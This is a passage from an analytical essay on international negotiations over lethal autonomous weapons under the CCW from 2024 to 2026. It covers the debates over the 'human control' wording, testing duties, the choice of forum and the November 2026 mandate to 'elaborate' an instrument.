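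It is less clear that the limit is needed in addition to the others. The bus is in danger because of the delay before the strike. A commander who can see the road and lets the weapon operate for only three minutes has removed most of that danger, and the drafts already prohibit use when the effects cannot be anticipated. Davison similarly described in 2021 how different kinds of control trade off against one another. The best argument for a fixed rule is that commanders under pressure will be tempted to stretch three minutes to thirty, but will find it harder to persuade themselves that a bus is a tank.

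### The wording on human control

The first rolling text called for "appropriate control" and "human judgement", but not for human control. Many delegations wanted to add "human" before "control" for clarity and accountability, while others replied that "control" alone reflected the current consensus. The omission matters because software can also control a weapon in some sense, for example when an onboard computer cancels a strike because it detects a red cross.

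By March 2025 the phrase was "context-appropriate human control and judgement". According to the United Nations transcript of that month's session, Australia called it a "pragmatic compromise" and dismissed the main alternative, "meaningful human control", as vague. Finland considered "context-appropriate" a necessary caveat to any mention of human control. Sweden thought the phrase captured the need for meaningful control and for adapting it to the setting. South Korea saw no consensus on "this long and complex term" and agreed with the United States that it should read "control and human judgment". Russia also objected to "context-appropriate".

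Australia also argued that the phrase was not an existing norm of humanitarian law, so it did not belong in the part of the text about how that law applies. In the December 2025 version, the phrase appears among the prohibitions and restrictions instead, with "judgement" now first. The move helped supporters of human control by attaching practical measures to the phrase, but it also removed the implication that the law already requires such control.

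The ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both want human control, but only the campaign makes meaningful human control itself the test of legality. The ICRC, as it repeated in June 2024, uses the concept of control to guide the drafting of specific rules. For example, the need for control is the reason for a time limit, and the commander's duty is to obey that limit.

The campaign's test could cover a design that no drafter had foreseen. But commanders would have to guess how much control is meaningful, and governments would tend to judge their own weapons generously. Specific rules are easier to check but also easier to design around. The drafts have moved towards the ICRC's approach. The July 2024 text prohibited weapons that operate without appropriate control or human judgement, whereas the December 2025 text has no such prohibition and lists measures through which states should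 ensure control.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than in principle. In March 2025 the campaign accepted that "context-appropriate" might mean the same in substance as "meaningful", and it saw the later parts of the rolling text as an attempt to spell out the kind of control required. It insisted on keeping the general statement because nothing else would tie those detailed measures to human control.

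Russia's position is further from both. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for compliance with the law but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. This keeps the principle of human control but makes it much less useful to other governments, because they would have no agreed standard for judging Russian weapons.

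When in den Bosch presented the adopted report at that meeting, he referred to "control and human judgment", the wording the United States had favoured eighteen months earlier. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the phrase to set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and to require no constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Few supporters of the two-tier approach should object to the point about constant control, since weapons in the second tier select their own targets. The denial of any new standard is more serious, because a government that shares Türkiye's reading can treat the phrase as describing what its forces already do.

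### Testing and life-cycle duties

People can limit a weapon's effects only if they know how it behaves. The July 2024 text therefore recommended rigorous testing, to give operators "a reliable expectation" of how the weapon would perform in the circumstances where they expect to use it. Article 36 (2025) found that the November 2024 version still contained no clear rule that users must know a weapon well enough to foresee what it might do where they deploy it.

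The December 2025 text came closer, recommending that states use testing, realistic simulations and training to ensure that each weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects are understood. It also recommended that they act against bias in data sets and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Another provision called for a new review whenever a modification significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its likely effects. This focus on function and effects, which the ICRC had recommended in June 2024, suits weapons that run on software because an update can change what they strike without altering any visible part.

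The legal status of these duties is unclear. The December text said that states "should" carry them out "in addition to their legal obligations", yet the First Additional Protocol already obliges its parties to review new weapons. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for the words about legal obligations to be deleted because it wanted the text to become a binding treaty. States outside the protocol, such as the United States, have an interest in keeping some distinction between these duties and legal obligations. On 3 September 2026, in den Bosch said that he had reworded the paragraph on these duties to allow for varying national obligations.

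In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC said states had to retain the requirement for human judgement and control and the four practical measures attached to it, and warned against losing their "current level of detail". It also defended the duty to test weapons in realistic and variable operational environments, and the requirement that their targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable. In its view, such requirements make human control meaningful. A supervisor who does not know what a weapon is likely to do next has little basis for deciding when to stop it.

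The adopted report still specifies how people are to exercise control and includes measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle. States removed the requirement of predictability and reliability on the last day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), they also removed the references to design and development, when engineers can most easily correct problems found in testing.

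In den Bosch also loosened the duty to ensure understanding in his revised draft. He explained on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would have to ensure only that it is possible. His concern was reasonable, because a ministry can prove that it issued a manual but not that an officer understood it. Under the looser wording, however, a clear manual might be enough even if nobody in the unit had read it.

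## Whether the text is good enough to negotiate from

The ICRC had a higher opinion of the drafts as a whole than of many of their paragraphs. In May 2023, it wrote that the structure of the expert group's conclusions "could form the basis" for new rules, even though the conclusions were non-binding and too general. It urged states to open formal negotiations and pointed to the 32 Latin American and Caribbean governments that had promoted a treaty in February. In *Future generations must be protected*, a statement to the group's March 2024 session, the ICRC asked the group to build on those conclusions.

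In November 2025, the ICRC agreed with 39 member states that the rolling text was "sufficiently developed to form the basis of negotiations", and it wanted these to begin in 2026. In a paper from August 2026, it called the elements in the July draft report a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It also described further elements as "indispensable", in particular a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

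### Sufficient but incomplete

A text can be good enough to start negotiating from without being good enough to sign. Delegations can start if they have an agreed definition, an order of topics and some settled wording to amend, but a finished treaty has to deal with the dangers that led states to want one. Norway relied on this distinction at the September 2026 preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that states should resolve the outstanding issues in the negotiations themselves, and added, "We just needed a starting point, and now we have one".

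A fixed baseline could spare a new group years of debate over what an autonomous weapon is. Governments had discussed these weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, which the United States acknowledged had "long eluded us". A baseline also weakens the argument that states must settle every hard issue before they negotiate. That argument would allow any government to postpone a treaty by keeping one issue open.

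These advantages depend on states keeping to the baseline. In August, the ICRC had urged states to retain provisions including the prohibition on attacks with unforeseeable effects and the requirement of predictable, reliable operation. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, Switzerland called the chair's revised draft the "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable".

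### The report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus the next day, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The report recommends that the review conference endorse the set of elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue. In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result".

The report no longer contained either the prohibition or the requirement that the ICRC had wanted to protect. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that the report failed to recognise the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Ireland regretted that references to ethical perspectives and to legal reviews of modified weapons had also been removed. Neither country blocked the report, nor did Switzerland, which called the outcome "a positive development". This preserved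 three years of work but also showed opponents that a declared minimum was negotiable.

Governments disagreed about whether the two-tier structure remained. France and Spain said it did, and France found the prohibitions clear. Cuba complained that the report did not reflect the two-tier approach, while Brazil said the language on prohibitions had become weaker.

The report does not include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature apparently failed too, since it would go beyond existing law and the ICRC described the report as recalling general principles and rules of humanitarian law. The ICRC called the lack of specific operational guidance "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end".

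Despite these losses, the ICRC again spoke of a "strong and sufficient basis", but this time it meant the report together with the work the group, the chair and states had done since 2024. On this view, negotiators could go back to the July draft or an earlier rolling text for provisions the group had dropped. The change also suggests that the ICRC was judging partly on timing. It evidently thought another round of discussion would be worse than starting from a thin text.

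It particularly wanted to stop states from simply renewing the group's mandate. Its delegate described the old mandate with a dozen words for "finished", including "concluded" and "discharged". Austria argued more plainly that another mandate to deliberate would not settle the issues left over from the last week, and that only work towards a concrete result could. This is plausible, because a government has little reason to trade concessions when nothing it agrees to will take effect.

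But negotiations under the CCW would also work by consensus. States that kept the ICRC's additions out of a non-binding report would have even more reason to keep them out of a treaty. They could also present the September elements as the most that everyone could accept. The likely result would be a protocol that repeats existing law and lets governments say they have dealt with the problem.

The history of landmines partly supports both the hope and the fear. The CCW's original protocol on mines, from 1980, was weak, and states strengthened it in 1996. Many of them still found it inadequate and agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention in 1997. The weak protocol did not prevent better rules, but they took sixteen to seventeen years. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, published in June 2026, warned that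 autonomous weapons were already "spreading fast".

### The case against negotiating a treaty

Russia objected to new law of any kind, however good the draft. At the preparatory meeting, it rejected even "preventive" restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm from attacks.

The United States put more weight on what the group had not settled, and said states needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about military practice. Settling these questions first makes sense because treaties are hard to amend, and a government that accepts a binding rule before it knows what the rule requires may later have to choose between violating it and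 interpreting it so loosely that it has no effect.

Norway replied that negotiators could hold expert meetings alongside their talks, as CCW members did in the early 2000s when they negotiated on explosive remnants of war. This answers the technical objection, since subgroups can work just as well within a negotiation, but not the objection of a government that opposes binding law in principle. In November the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, which suggests that technical detail was not its only concern.

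Singapore shared the aspiration for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". A ban that only Ireland and Costa Rica observed would protect few people. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had addressed this objection in 2024, saying that humanitarian treaties save lives even if some states never ratify them, because they influence government policies and the arms industry's choices.

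The evidence from the mine ban is again mixed. The United States never joined it but restricted its own use of anti-personnel mines for years, then supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Outside pressure of this kind probably works best on weapons that armed forces can do without. The Pentagon's creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026 suggests that autonomous weapons may not be among them.

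### The choice of forum

Reaching Critical Will and Article 36 wanted a treaty but doubted that the CCW could produce a good one. They argued in 2024 that consensus would weaken the text and that the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote, was the better forum. The definition was weakened repeatedly that August, which supported their argument.

According to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, members held the convention's annual meeting that November informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation. A veto can therefore affect who takes part as well as what the text contains, which matters to the ICRC because it is an observer.

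The Arms Trade Treaty is an encouraging precedent for using the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. But a vote cannot make a state join. Russia has not joined the treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

Not everyone who opposed moving the talks opposed a treaty. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned that work in several forums would deepen divisions. India and South Korea also feared fragmentation. The Assembly had so far encouraged the CCW rather than replaced it. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a resolution that year called on CCW members to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

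The ICRC cared more about getting a binding instrument than about which forum produced it. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it explained how states could draft one. It also credited discussions in the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly with laying the groundwork. Davison, too, was open to either a CCW protocol or another treaty. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, addressed to informal UN consultations outside the CCW in May 2025, Spoljaric (2025) argued for a treaty while acknowledging progress in the expert group.

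The ICRC's immediate request narrowed over Spoljaric's joint appeals with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In October 2023, they called on world leaders to negotiate specific prohibitions and restrictions by 2026, and the ICRC argued in its release that clear red lines would benefit all states. On 25 August 2026, with no negotiations under way, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people. They described the CCW's November conference as "the clearest path available" to negotiations.

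By then the ICRC was asking specifically for a new CCW protocol. The choice was understandable, because the expert group had a text and the major military powers were taking part, but it made the next step depend on a conference that any one member could obstruct. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of at least eighteen parties can have a conference called to consider a new protocol. That might bypass a veto on starting talks, but the practice of consensus would still make them difficult to finish.

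### The review conference of November 2026

According to the peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate from the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the expert group's March session, partly because a group of African states joined them. Halfway through the review conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, although a state can support a binding instrument without accepting a particular draft as its basis.

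Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, draws on reports by Politico and NPR to recount that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegations talked informally to get around the veto and reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

Under the decision, states will "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, and the expert group has until 2028 to present its results. The wording doesn't specify whether the instrument will be legally binding, so it could be a protocol, optional guidelines or a mixture of the two.

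The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group's task is now the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" does not exclude treaty-making. In 2019, the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments went on to negotiate a binding treaty. But that resolution named a convention as the goal, whereas the CCW decision leaves the goal open. The decision also omits the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which Russia had opposed, so it does not commit states to a two-tier text.

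Russia was not alone in resisting. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swissinfo report that lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had also resisted binding rules. These accounts come from people on one side of the dispute, but they fit the cautious statements that several of those governments made in September.

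Some European supporters of regulation had also been open to compromise. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. In September, Switzerland and Norway had been willing to combine legal rules with other measures. A hybrid could attract more military powers, and it would let states put detailed testing practices in guidelines that are easier to update. But the prohibitions could end up in the non-binding part.

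Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico they did so because they feared leaving with nothing. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots considered it the lowest common denominator.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and renewed its call for one. Its complaint is well founded on both counts, since the decision leaves the legal form open and postpones the group's report until 2028, two years after the target Guterres and Spoljaric had set.

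Three days after the conference, Spoljaric argued for human control at the UN Security Council in *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026). On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, called on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC had expected to pursue that ban in treaty negotiations. Supporters of the ban must now press for it in another expert group, and states have not yet agreed that the instrument will be a treaty.
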